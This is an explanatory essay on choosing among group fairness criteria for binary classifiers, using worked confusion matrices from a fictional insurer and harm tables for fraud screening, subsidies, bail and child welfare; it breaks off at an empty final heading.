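# Choosing a group fairness criterion by the cost of classification errors

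## Classification errors and the three families of group fairness criteria

Research on group fairness compares how algorithmic decision-making systems treat different groups of people, such as men and women or members of different ethnic groups. It usually studies binary classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will probably repay and borrowers who probably will not. Banks, insurers, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use these programs to help decide whom to lend to, investigate, treat or detain. Almost all classifiers make mistakes, and those mistakes can affect one group more than another.

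Statistical criteria for fairness require some statistic to be equal across groups. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) count dozens of proposed criteria and reduce them to three families: independence, separation and sufficiency. Most of these criteria cannot be satisfied at the same time when the predicted trait is more common in one group than in the other, so whoever builds or audits a classifier has to choose among them. A common way to choose is to ask which kind of error does more harm. Answering that requires precise definitions of the error rates, because the same wrong decision counts toward several of them.

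### An insurance fraud classifier

*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) explains the statistics through a fictional insurer. Its staff cannot check every claim, so a classifier flags some claims for investigation and the insurer pays the rest promptly. An investigation requires labour from the company, and the policyholder has to spend time on extra questions and paperwork.

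The example has 63 claims, 42 from men and 21 from women. Each claim has a prediction and a recorded label, fraudulent or legitimate, that counts as the truth. A positive prediction means that the classifier flags the claim for action, which here is bad for the claimant. Labels and predictions combine to give four outcomes, and a confusion matrix is a table that counts the claims in each.

| | Men, flagged | Men, not flagged | Women, flagged | Women, not flagged |
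|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 7 true positives | 7 false negatives | 2 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| Legitimate | 6 false positives | 22 true negatives | 6 false positives | 8 true negatives |

The classifier wrongly flagged six men and six women, but men filed twice as many claims, so the equal counts do not show equal treatment. Comparing groups of different sizes requires rates, and each rate divides a count from the matrix by a larger total. Most of the confusion in this field comes from losing track of which total a rate uses.

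| Rate | What it measures | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | fraudulent claims, out of all claims | 14/42 = 0.33 | 7/21 = 0.33 |
| Selection rate | flagged claims, out of all claims | 13/42 = 0.31 | 8/21 = 0.38 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged claims, out of legitimate claims | 6/28 = 0.21 | 6/14 = 0.43 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | missed claims, out of fraudulent claims | 7/14 = 0.50 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
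| False discovery rate (FDR) | legitimate claims, out of flagged claims | 6/13 = 0.46 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| False omission rate (FOR) | fraudulent claims, out of unflagged claims | 7/29 = 0.24 | 5/13 = 0.38 |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged claims, out of all claims | 6/42 = 0.14 | 6/21 = 0.29 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of fraudulent claims that the classifier flags, which equals one minus the FNR. It is 50 percent for men and 29 percent for women. Precision, or the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, which equals one minus the FDR. It is 54 percent for men and 25 percent for women.

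Six women were wrongly flagged, and the error rate this gives depends on the denominator. An honest woman about to file a claim wants to know her risk of a needless investigation, which is the FPR, 43 percent (6 of 14 honest claims). An investigator opening a woman's flagged file wants to know how likely the claim is to be honest, which is the FDR, 75 percent (6 of 8 flagged claims). Someone measuring the burden on women policyholders as a whole divides by all 21 claims and gets 29 percent.

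Error rates with different denominators are easy to confuse. Ruf and Detyniecki cite the false omission rates, 24 and 38 percent, and conclude that fraud by women is more likely to go undetected. The conclusion is right, but the chance that a fraudulent claim goes undetected is the FNR, which is 50 percent for men and 71 percent for women. In its explanation of a welfare fraud model, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes false positives as a share of people whom the model wrongly suspects, which fits the false positive share better than the FPR. In Ruf and Detyniecki's insurance example, the text gives the proportion of unflagged claims as 0.42 for men and 0.67 for women, but the matrices give 0.69 and 0.62. The text thus reverses which gender the classifier clears more often, and the matrices are the figures to trust.

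With so few claims, none of these gaps is solid evidence about the classifier. Only seven women filed fraudulent claims, so changing the decision on one of them moves the women's FNR by 14 percentage points. If the classifier had picked its 12 wrong flags from the 42 honest claims without regard to gender, six or more would still have fallen on women about one time in seven. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) objects to the habit of computing one figure per group and comparing the gap with a fixed limit, because it raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group. The definitions that follow use the fictional counts as if they were exact.

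### Independence, separation and sufficiency

In the notation for the three families, *A* is the group, *Y* is the label and *Ŷ* is the prediction. The sign ⊥ means that two quantities are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other, and a vertical bar means "given".

| Family | Condition | Figures that must be equal across groups | Named criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
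| Independence | *Ŷ* ⊥ *A* | selection rate | demographic parity |
| Separation | *Ŷ* ⊥ *A* given *Y* | FPR and FNR | equalised odds (both), equal opportunity (FNR only), predictive equality (FPR only) |
| Sufficiency | *Y* ⊥ *A* given *Ŷ* | FDR and FOR | predictive parity (FDR only), calibration within groups (for scores) |

Independence means that knowing a claimant's gender doesn't help predict whether the classifier flagged the claim. For a yes-or-no classifier, this requires equal selection rates, which is called demographic parity or statistical parity. The insurer's classifier doesn't meet this criterion, because it flagged 31 percent of men's claims and 38 percent of women's.

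The insurer could equalize the flagging rates by flagging three more men, since 16 out of 42 equals 8 out of 21. The criterion allows all three to be honest, in which case the men's FPR would rise from 0.21 to 0.32 and no woman would be better off. Barocas and his co-authors make the same point with a company that hires at equal rates from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen hires then perform worse, which gives their group a bad record. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add that when the groups have different base rates, demographic parity rules out even a classifier that makes no errors.

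Those defects are serious, but they arise because independence ignores the label, which is also why it still works where nobody trusts the label. It also suits settings where proportional representation is itself the aim. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) finds it natural for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting which defendants will reoffend.

Separation takes the true label into account. It requires the classifier's decision to flag a claim to be independent of gender among legitimate claims, and also among fraudulent ones. Hardt et al. call this equalised odds. A perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates, but a classifier that works well only for the majority does not. The insurer's classifier violates both conditions, because honest women face twice the FPR of honest men and it misses a larger share of fraud by women than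 by men.

Two weaker criteria each keep half of the condition. Equal opportunity, also from Hardt and his co-authors, requires equal recall and therefore equal FNR. Predictive equality requires equal FPR. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines it for pretrial detention, where it requires courts to detain the same proportion of each racial group among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released.

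The name "equal opportunity" is misleading in a fraud case. Hardt and his co-authors had in mind a positive label that marks the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan, so that equal recall gives creditworthy people in both groups the same chance of getting a loan. For the insurer, the same formula equalises the chance that a fraudster gets caught, and predictive equality is the criterion that protects honest claimants. If the insurer made legitimate claims the positive class, equal opportunity and predictive equality would trade places, as would FDR and FOR, but the three families would stay the same. Barocas and his co-authors call this reversal a frequent source of confusion. It is safer to write down who is in the denominator before naming the criterion.

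Sufficiency instead starts from the prediction and compares how often it is right for each group. Once the investigator knows whether the classifier flagged a claim, the claimant's gender must add no information about whether the claim is fraudulent. In the insurer's data gender adds a good deal, since flags are right 54 percent of the time on men's claims and 25 percent on women's. An investigator who noticed this would have a reason to take flags on women's claims less seriously.

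Terminology is least consistent in this family. Chouldechova defines predictive parity as equal precision, which is the same as equal FDR. Ruf and Detyniecki follow that usage and reserve "conditional use accuracy equality" for the full condition on both FDR and FOR. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use "predictive parity" for the full condition and note that other authors mean only half of it. The term also resembles "predictive equality", which belongs to a different family and can favour a different group. Separation has several names too. Chouldechova calls equal FPR and FNR "error rate balance", and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists "disparate mistreatment" as another name for equalised odds.

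### Calibration applies to scores

Many classifiers do not produce a yes or a no directly. They compute a score, often an estimate of the probability that the label is positive, and flag every case at or above a decision threshold. Calibration is a property of that score. Among people with a score of 0.3, about 30 percent should turn out to have a positive label. Calibration within groups means that this holds in each group separately. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, state it for bins of people with the same score, and in symbols it reads

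P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*) = *s*, for every score *s* and every group *a*.

The reason for wanting scores to be calibrated within each group is practical. If a score of 0.3 meant a 20 percent risk for men and a 40 percent risk for women, anyone using the scores would have an incentive to interpret the same score differently depending on the person's sex.

Chouldechova's definition is slightly looser than calibration within groups. It requires a given score to mean the same risk in both groups, but the score need not equal that risk. This is sufficiency applied to scores, and Barocas and his co-authors prove that such a score can be calibrated within groups just by relabelling its values. For example, if a 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 corresponds to a 60 percent risk in every group, the 7 is relabelled as 0.6, and the other values are relabelled in the same way.

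Even when a score is calibrated within groups, decisions made by applying a threshold to it can still have different FDRs across groups. Suppose that the insurer flags every claim with a score of 0.5 or more, and that all such claims score either 0.6 or 0.9. Of 200 flagged men, 100 have the lower score and 100 the higher. Calibration then implies 60 plus 90 frauds, a precision of 75 percent. Of 200 flagged women, 180 have the lower score and 20 the higher, which gives 108 plus 18 frauds and a precision of 63 percent. A given score implies the same probability of fraud for both genders, but a flagged claim is less likely to be fraudulent if it comes from a woman, because more of the flagged women have scores near the threshold. Benger and Ligett show that even a score equal to each person's true probability usually violates sufficiency after a single threshold is applied. By contrast, if a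 score satisfies independence or separation, so does any decision made by applying a common threshold to it.

Ruf and Detyniecki blur this distinction. They correctly introduce calibration as a condition on the score, but then write that aligning FDR and FOR achieves it. They move further from calibration when they explain the insurance case as men and women having equal chances of a legitimate claim being investigated without cause. That is equal FPR, which belongs to separation. Their matrices contain no scores, so nobody can tell from them whether the fictional classifier is calibrated.

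The difference matters when choosing a criterion, because calibration within groups often requires no special effort. Barocas and his co-authors trained a standard random forest model to predict income from United States census data for California, Texas and Florida, without trying to make it fair. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Ordinary training tends to produce such calibration when the data include group membership or other attributes that reveal it. A vendor who reports that a score is calibrated within groups may therefore be reporting little more than competent training, and the report does not establish the error rates of the resulting decisions.

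### What equal base rates conceal

In the fictional insurer's data, one third of men's claims and one third of women's claims are fraudulent. These equal base rates simplify the arithmetic, but they also mean that the example cannot show the criteria in conflict. Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that calibration within groups can coexist with their score-based version of equal error rates only when prediction is perfect or when base rates are equal, as they are here.

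If a group's base rate is π, the true positives make up π(1 − FNR) of the group, the false negatives π × FNR, the false positives (1 − π) × FPR and the true negatives (1 − π)(1 − FPR). Base rate, FPR and FNR therefore determine the whole confusion matrix, so two groups with the same values for all three also have the same values for every other rate, including FDR, FOR and the selection rate. Benger and Ligett derive the selection rate as (π − FOR)/(precision − FOR), so groups with the same base rate, precision and FOR must also have the same selection rate and error rates, provided that precision differs from FOR, meaning that a flag carries some information.

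Ruf and Detyniecki's own repair illustrates this. In a modified version of the example, with 36 men and 27 women, they set the men's matrix to 8 true positives, 4 false negatives, 4 false positives and 20 true negatives, and the women's to 6, 3, 3 and 15. They present the result as calibration, but every other rate is also equal across genders, with recall at 0.67, FDR at 0.33 and FOR at 0.17. If the base rates were unequal, only perfect prediction could equalize all these rates.

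Even when base rates are equal, a classifier can satisfy one criterion and violate others. Equal selection rates can coexist with very unequal errors. In another of the paper's variants, the classifier flags a third of each gender's claims but catches 25 percent of the fraud by men and 67 percent of the fraud by women. Equalising one error rate can also leave others unequal. If the insurer cleared three of the six wrongly flagged women in the original 63 claims, predictive equality would hold, because the FPR would be 3/14 for women and 6/28 for men, which are equal. But the FDR would still be higher for women (0.60 against 0.46), fraud by women would still go undetected more often, and the gap in selection rates would be reversed, with 24 percent of women's claims flagged and 31 percent of men's.

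An insurer with real data, in which base rates differ between groups, therefore cannot meet every criterion with one classifier and has to choose among them. A criterion's popularity is not enough to justify choosing it. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the widely used software toolkit Fairlearn, warns that "common usage does not imply correct usage". Ruf and Detyniecki propose a decision tree, the Fairness Compass, that leads from questions about the application to a criterion. Whatever method the insurer uses, it will have to explain the result to the people it harms. The matrices show that honest women are twice as likely as honest men to be investigated needlessly, and that the classifier misses a larger share of fraud by women than by men. Which gap to close first depends on how each kind of error affects the people subjected to it, which the matrices do not measure.

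## Listing who is harmed by each kind of error

A harm table has the same four cells as a confusion matrix, but each cell describes what the decision does to people instead of counting cases. Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng (2023), in *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems*, used such a table in a workshop at a public policy conference, where participants were to fill it in before they chose a metric. According to Cheng, Ghani and Rodolfa (2023), in *Fairness Tree Workshop*, teams usually pick a metric arbitrarily or compute every disparity they can. Filling in the table first is worthwhile because a team that has already seen its disparities can easily persuade itself to focus on whichever harm its classifier happens to distribute evenly.

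### Harm tables for fraud screening and for a subsidy

For the fictional insurer, a harm table might look like this:

| | Claimant | Insurer | Other policyholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, flagged | loses the payout, may face prosecution | saves the payout, pays for the investigation | stop funding this fraud |
| Legitimate, flagged (false positive) | waits for the money, answers questions, feels accused | pays for a pointless investigation, may lose a customer | share the cost through premiums |
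| Fraudulent, not flagged (false negative) | keeps money that the insurer did not owe | loses the payout | share the loss through premiums |
| Legitimate, not flagged | gets prompt payment | pays what it owes, cheaply | no effect |

A false positive harms one honest claimant. A false negative benefits the fraudster it misses, and its cost spreads thinly over the insurer and everyone who pays premiums. Whether the fraudster's gain should count is a moral question, but listing it stops people from assuming that every error hurts the person it concerns. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) makes this point formally. A more accurate algorithm helps a person who dislikes both errors equally and hurts a person who likes both equally, so nobody can compare algorithms by their effect on welfare without assuming something about such preferences.

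The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) uses a scarce subsidy as its example of help. Suppose a city can pay 100 subsidies and 300 applicants qualify.

| | Applicant | City | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies, selected | gets the money | achieves its purpose | have one subsidy fewer to share |
| Does not qualify, selected (false positive) | gets money meant for someone else | wastes a subsidy | one who qualifies goes without |
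| Qualifies, passed over (false negative) | goes without, may not apply again | fails at its purpose, may face an appeal | one of them gets the subsidy instead |
| Does not qualify, passed over | loses nothing due to them | keeps the subsidy for someone else | keep their chance |

Because subsidies are scarce, every false positive adds one false negative. Even a perfect classifier would leave 200 qualified applicants without a subsidy, an FNR of 67 percent. If 20 subsidies go to people who do not qualify, 220 qualified applicants miss out and the FNR rises to 73 percent. If the city could pay everyone, a false positive would cost taxpayers money but would not harm any applicant.

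The cells for correct decisions need as much care as the cells for errors, because the harm from an error is only the loss of what the correct decision would have achieved. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies early warning systems, which colleges use to predict which students will drop out so that advisers can contact them. It cites earlier findings of little evidence that this contact keeps students enrolled. If it doesn't, a student whom the system misses has lost very little, and comparing miss rates measures unequal access to something of doubtful value.

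### Punitive and assistive interventions

Several selection guides reduce the harm table to the question of whether the action burdens the person selected (a punitive intervention) or helps them (an assistive intervention). The paper on the audit toolkit *Aequitas* (2018) explains which error to compare across groups in each case. For assistive interventions it is the false negative, because missing someone who needs help can hurt them, while giving extra help to someone who doesn't need it does not. For punitive interventions it is the false positive, because the action hurts people who receive it by mistake. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) applies the same rule to allocating benefits (assistive) and denying bail (punitive).

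*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) derives the rule for punitive systems from the presumption of innocence, an old legal principle under which a court accepts more wrongful acquittals in order to reduce wrongful convictions. The rule identifies false positives as the relevant error but doesn't specify the denominator, so it could refer to either the FPR or the FDR.

In effect, the rule uses only the first column of the harm table. That is reasonable in the insurance case, where the losses in the other columns are small for each person. It is less obviously reasonable in a bail hearing, where a false negative can lead to a violent crime against a third party. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) treats both errors as potentially harmful to individuals and to the community. Anyone who calls bail denial punitive without considering the other harms has decided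 that harm to the defendant outweighs harm to the victim. There are good arguments for that decision, but they should be stated.

The label also depends on what people do with the prediction. Courts can use a forecast of reoffending to detain people, but *Case Study* (2020) describes a programme that uses a forecast of new misdemeanour charges to prepare offers of social services. Staff act on a recommendation only if the person comes back on a new charge, so someone the model wrongly flags receives nothing, and the staff have wasted some effort. The people harmed are those who come back and have no plan prepared for them.

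### Actions that both help and burden

A child welfare agency that uses a risk score to decide which reports to investigate cannot classify an investigation as simply punitive or assistive, because it affects parents and children differently. An investigation may protect a child in danger, and failing to investigate may be catastrophic for that child. For falsely suspected parents, an investigation is an intrusion that carries the threat of losing their child, and the child may suffer from it too. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) lists unfair investigations among the real harms that vulnerable people have suffered from algorithmic systems. The harm table therefore needs separate columns for parents and child. Since both kinds of error can cause serious harm, the agency has to watch both error rates or weigh one against the other. Some critics would start with the risk models themselves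 rather than their errors. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), a study with people affected by the system, ends by arguing against the current models. A harm table can include that objection only if the people filling it in can also list harms from correct predictions.

Mistakenly approving a loan can harm the borrower as well as the bank. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who showed that equalising selection rates can give a disadvantaged group many loans that its members cannot afford and later default on. A lender who treats credit as assistive and considers only wrongful refusals will miss this harm.

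Outreach is the mildest of the mixed cases. Ghani and his co-authors describe projects in Kansas that offer mental health care to people at risk of returning to jail or reaching a crisis. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* suggests judging the harm of an unnecessary offer by how welcome it is and how much it restricts the person. McConvey and her co-authors give a composite example of unwelcome help that draws on fieldwork with college advisers. A nineteen-year-old who is the first in her family to attend college is managing well, but the system flags her, largely because of her postal code, her funding source and her family's education. She takes the adviser's message as a judgement that she does not belong.

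### When a flag only starts an inquiry

In many systems, including the insurer's classifier, a flag only sends the case to a person who investigates it. The entry for a false positive should then describe the investigation rather than the penalty that might follow. The harm the investigation causes depends on details outside the model, such as whether the insurer withholds payment in the meantime.

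Human checking also corrects only false positives. An investigator can clear an honest claimant who was flagged, but nobody reviews the files that the classifier didn't flag, so a false negative usually stands. This is a reason to take false negatives more seriously than the label "punitive" suggests, provided that the inquiry puts little burden on claimants and the checking works.

Minor harms can add up when a system screens millions of people. European Union law requires member states to screen airline booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime, and an official must review each hit before passing it on. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, cite an estimate that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy would flag about 500,000 innocent passengers a year, because so few travellers are criminals.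 Most would never learn they were flagged, but some would face questions at the airport.

These researchers surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland to find out how many false alarms people would accept. Each respondent saw a scenario with 200 passengers, in which the system had raised between 1 and 30 false alarms and caught between 0 and 4 real suspects, and then chose whether to prioritize catching criminals or protecting privacy. The answers implied that about 26 false alarms per 200 passengers were acceptable in air travel and about 22 in sea travel. (The paper calls these false positive rates of 13 and 11 percent, but they are false positive shares, because they divide by all passengers.) The number of real suspects caught made no detectable difference. That is strange if respondents were weighing benefit against harm, and the researchers question whether people can account for privacy harms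 to others. Only about 2 percent of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. The survey did not cover missed suspects, so it measures tolerance for false alarms but not how people weigh them against missed suspects.

### The naming trap

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which outcome is called "positive". Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, of whom 80 would repay and 20 would default. The bank refuses 10 of the 80 and approves 5 of the 20.

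| | If "positive" means "will default" | If "positive" means "will repay" |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrower refused, 10 of 80 | false positive, FPR 12.5 percent | false negative, FNR 12.5 percent |
| Bad borrower approved, 5 of 20 | false negative, FNR 25 percent | false positive, FPR 25 percent |

If a lending model predicts repayment instead of default, false positives become false negatives and vice versa, but the same people are affected at the same rates. An auditor who regards refusal as punitive, and has learned to equalise false positive rates (FPR) for punitive decisions, might do so for a model that predicts repayment. This would equalise the rate at which defaulters get loans. Good borrowers in one group may still be refused twice as often as good borrowers in the other.

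Published work uses both conventions. Amsterdam's handbook treats a woman whom a bank wrongly denies a loan as a false negative. In *Fairness Theatre* the model predicts success, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who uses up an appointment. A reader who applied the rule "assistive means false negatives" to those results would protect successful students from unnecessary meetings. It is safer to label the rows of the harm table in ordinary words, such as "struggling student, not contacted", and to translate the labels into FPR or FNR only after everyone has agreed on the harms.

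### Disagreement over which error is worse

The workshop by Ghani and his co-authors includes a completed table for diabetes screening. A patient who needs screening and does not get it is harmed. Unnecessary screening leaves the patient roughly unaffected but wastes the programme administrator's money. In the slides, the administrator therefore prioritises the FPR and the person affected prioritises the FNR, though neither is mistaken about the facts.

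Part of this conflict disappears when the number of places is fixed. As with the subsidy, each place given to someone without need then excludes one more person with need, so the administrator and the patients as a body want the same improvement. The conflict can return when they compare groups, because the group with more wasted places may not be the one with more missed patients.

For *I think this is fair* (2026, first released in September 2025), Luo, Nakao and colleagues spent nearly two hours with each of 30 people without AI expertise. The participants examined a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit. They picked the features on which it should not discriminate, such as gender or age, chose a fairness metric for each feature and set how much unfairness they would tolerate. The analysis covers the 26 participants who focused on outcomes rather than on which information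 the model should use. They produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric.

| Metric | Times chosen | Compares error rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness (changing the feature leaves the decision unchanged) | 31 | no |
| The participant's own definition | 28 | in some cases |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | yes |
| Conditional statistical parity (equal approval among people alike in some legitimate respect) | 18 | no |
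| Consistency (similar people get similar decisions) | 18 | no |
| Equalised odds | 10 | yes |
| Demographic parity | 0 | no |

More than half of the choices, 67 of 128, were for metrics that ignore the true label. The participants who made them mostly wanted irrelevant facts to make no difference, and comparing the harms of different errors does not address that. When participants chose a metric based on a single error rate, it was nearly always equal opportunity, which here concerns wrongly refusing creditworthy applicants. At most three choices were for predictive equality, which here concerns approving bad risks. This pattern fits the borrower's column of a harm table, although nobody asked the participants which mistake was worse. Most of the 30 recruits were in their twenties. Of the 26, 20 used different metrics for different features, which is hard to reconcile with any procedure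 that ends in one criterion per application.

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, gave 837 crowdworkers in the United States twenty choices between two hypothetical job-matching models and inferred how much weight each person put on seven metrics. Of the two largest clusters, with 377 and 368 people, one favoured specificity (one minus the FPR) over precision (one minus the FDR), and the other did the reverse. Both metrics count the same mistake, an applicant whom the model wrongly expects an employer to hire, so the clusters differed more about the denominator than about the error. Being an employer or an employee made little difference to which of the two clusters a person fell into. Twenty answers are few for estimating seven overlapping preferences, and about 95 percent of the participants had built a machine learning model, so the result is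 weak evidence about ordinary job seekers.

The strongest evidence on whose opinion to ask comes from welfare. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first two, participants rated how willing they were to let AI decide benefit claims faster if it also wrongly rejected more of them. Claimants were less willing than other people, by nearly 6 points on a 100-point scale in both countries. Each group was also asked to answer as the other would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the American study and by 4.2 points in the British one, where participants were paid for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant personally, or having claimed other benefits in the past, did not detectably improve their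 guesses. Claimants also misjudged non-claimants in the American study, but not detectably in the British one. The gaps are modest, and the studies tested a trade-off between speed and one kind of error, not between the two kinds of error. They still show that outsiders are not reliable substitutes for the people affected, even when they try to answer as those people would and are paid for accuracy.

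### Who should fill in the table

Developers should not list the harms alone. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy, and fairness often ranked below model performance, deadlines and missing features in their projects. A team in that position will tend to list the harms its employer already measures.

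In the workshops of Cheng and her co-authors, participants play each stakeholder in turn. This is an easy way to discover that a column is missing, but the welfare studies give a reason not to trust what the players write in it. Amsterdam's handbook has a better procedure, in which data scientists, decision makers and a representative sample of the people the model may affect meet to consider how each type of error can do harm. The sample has to represent those people rather than the public. In the representative American sample, only one person in five claimed benefits, so an average over everyone would have mostly reflected the views of people with no claim at stake.

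It also helps to recruit people from each cell. An insurer can find honest customers it investigated and cleared, and a city can find applicants it refused who later won an appeal. People whom a system passed over without notice are much harder to reach, because many do not know it considered them. Organisations that work with them may have to speak on their behalf.

Each party should fill in its own copy of the table before anyone merges them. Some differences will be factual, such as how long an investigation delays a payment, which the insurer can look up. Others will remain after everyone agrees on the facts, because one error harms the administrator and the other harms the patient. Someone who has the authority to decide whose loss counts for more, and who answers to both sides, should settle these disagreements and write down the reasons before the team assigns numbers to any of the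 harms.

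## When error rates should not decide

People can use a harm table to decide which mistake is worse only if they trust the record of mistakes and agree that mistakes are what they should compare. In the Fairness Compass, Ruf and Detyniecki place questions about policy, base rates and labels before questions about errors. Some answers rule out every criterion that uses the label, leaving independence, which requires only equal selection rates.

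### A policy of equal representation

Sometimes a law, a regulation or an organisation's own guidelines already set the share of places a group should have. Ruf and Detyniecki give the example of universities that want more students from disadvantaged backgrounds. Such a university assumes that these applicants have the same academic potential as others, and it regards their weaker schooling as an injustice rather than a personal shortcoming. It therefore does not admit fewer of them for having lower exam results, even if this makes its predictions of grades less accurate. The estimated cost of wrong admissions cannot overturn this policy, because some of the admissions counted as wrong are ones the university wants.

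Equal representation can mean equal numbers or equal proportions. Suppose ten women and two men apply for a job. An employer could interview two women and two men for equal numbers, or five women and one man for equal proportions. Only the second choice satisfies independence, because half of each group gets an interview. With equal numbers, every man gets an interview but only one woman in five does, and if ten more women apply, a woman's chance falls to one in ten. Ruf and Detyniecki also list equal numbers under independence, as "equal selection parity", but equal numbers meet the definition only when the groups are the same size. Equal numbers suit a committee that needs both points of view, but they are hard to defend when every applicant has the same claim to an opportunity.

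### Two views of unequal base rates

Without such a policy, the choice depends on why the groups' base rates differ. Ruf and Detyniecki take two opposing worldviews from a 2016 paper by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. According to "what you see is what you get", the data contain no structural bias, so a recorded difference between groups is real. According to "we're all equal", the groups have the same true base rate, so a recorded difference is a bias that should be corrected.

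Anyone who trusts labels that show one group to be qualified more often than another has to accept unequal selection rates, because an accurate classifier will produce them, and can use the labels to compare error rates. Someone who believes that the groups are equally qualified and the labels are wrong has to regard a gap in selection rates as an error in itself. Suppose the labels mark 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of another as qualified, when the true figure is 50 percent for both. A classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly has a measured error rate of zero, yet it passes over at least two in five of the second group's qualified members.

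A person can hold different worldviews about different problems. Ruf and Detyniecki point out that women and men have equal base rates for diabetes, while 99 percent of breast cancer occurs in women. A breast cancer programme that referred both sexes at the same rate would be absurd. They consider it reasonable to attribute differences in university entrance exam results among ethnic groups to unequal opportunities.

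The phrase "we're all equal" also combines two different reasons for equal selection rates. As Fairlearn explains, anyone who uses demographic parity assumes either that the data misrepresent the world or that the data are accurate and the world is unjust. If the data are wrong, the extra people selected are as able as anyone else. If the world is unjust, some of them may do worse on the measure used because of the effects of deprivation. A university can respond with extra teaching, but a lender who changes only the approval rate may leave people with debts they cannot repay. Fairlearn's guide warns that equal selection rates may not be a useful measure of fairness if neither assumption is true.

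### Labels that cannot serve as the truth

An error rate compares decisions with labels, so it is only as reliable as the labels. A biopsy settles whether a tumour is malignant, and people can reliably sort photographs of animals by species. But some labels record opinions. Ruf and Detyniecki give the example of people who describe photographs in words and have to choose which objects to name. A supervisor's rating of an employee is also an opinion, as were some of the labels behind Amsterdam's welfare fraud model. Ruf and Detyniecki advise developers to try correcting such labels first, and to choose independence if the correction fails.

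Biased ratings can hide unequal errors. In a small example, reviewers rate job applicants as qualified or unqualified, and a classifier learns from the ratings. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are truly qualified. The reviewers rate everyone in group A correctly but mark 20 of the qualified applicants in group B as unqualified. In both groups, the classifier selects 80 percent of the applicants rated qualified and 20 percent of those rated unqualified.

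| | Group A | Group B, by the ratings | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 40 | 24 | 28 |
| Qualified, passed over | 10 | 6 | 22 |
| Unqualified, selected | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Unqualified, passed over | 40 | 56 | 40 |
| FNR | 20% | 20% | 44% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 38% |

An auditor who relies on the ratings will find identical error rates and report that the classifier satisfies equalised odds, but it passes over 44 percent of the qualified applicants in group B, against 20 percent in group A. The 44 percent figure assumes that the classifier selects 4 of the 20 applicants whom the reviewers marked down, the same proportion as among the others rated unqualified. Even if all 14 selected applicants who were rated unqualified came from those 20, the true FNR for group B would be 24 percent.

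Comparing precision would mislead the auditor further, because the classifier would look too lenient towards group B, the group it treats worse. According to the ratings, 80 percent of the people selected from group A are qualified, but only 63 percent of those selected from group B.

The selection rates are 50 and 38 percent, and they would be the same if the reviewers had been right and group B had only 30 qualified applicants. The records would be identical in both cases, so no statistic calculated from them can show which worldview is correct. The employer needs other evidence, such as new ratings from reviewers who do not know each applicant's group.

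#### Outcomes seen only for some people

In other applications the label is a matter of fact, but the organisation learns it only for the people it selects. A bank learns whether a borrower will repay only if it makes the loan, and an insurer learns whether a claim is fraudulent only if it investigates. Predictions of reoffending have a related problem, since the police may never catch someone who reoffends.

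Suppose the insurer with 63 claims records every claim it did not investigate as legitimate. Its records then contain no missed fraud, so the FNR appears to be zero for both genders, although the true figures are 50 percent for men and 71 percent for women. The recorded FPR is also too low, because the missed frauds are counted as legitimate claims. It is 17 percent for men (6/35) instead of 21, and 32 percent for women (6/19) instead of 43.

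The FDR is still correct, at 46 and 75 percent, because it concerns only the flagged claims and the insurer investigated all of those. Missing outcomes rule out comparisons that depend on what happened to the people who were not flagged, but they do not by themselves force anyone to choose independence. To make those comparisons, the insurer could investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. It could then estimate the FOR for each gender and, with the counts of flagged claims, every other rate. Some honest customers would be investigated just to collect these statistics, and the harm table should include that burden too.

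#### Predicting spending instead of need

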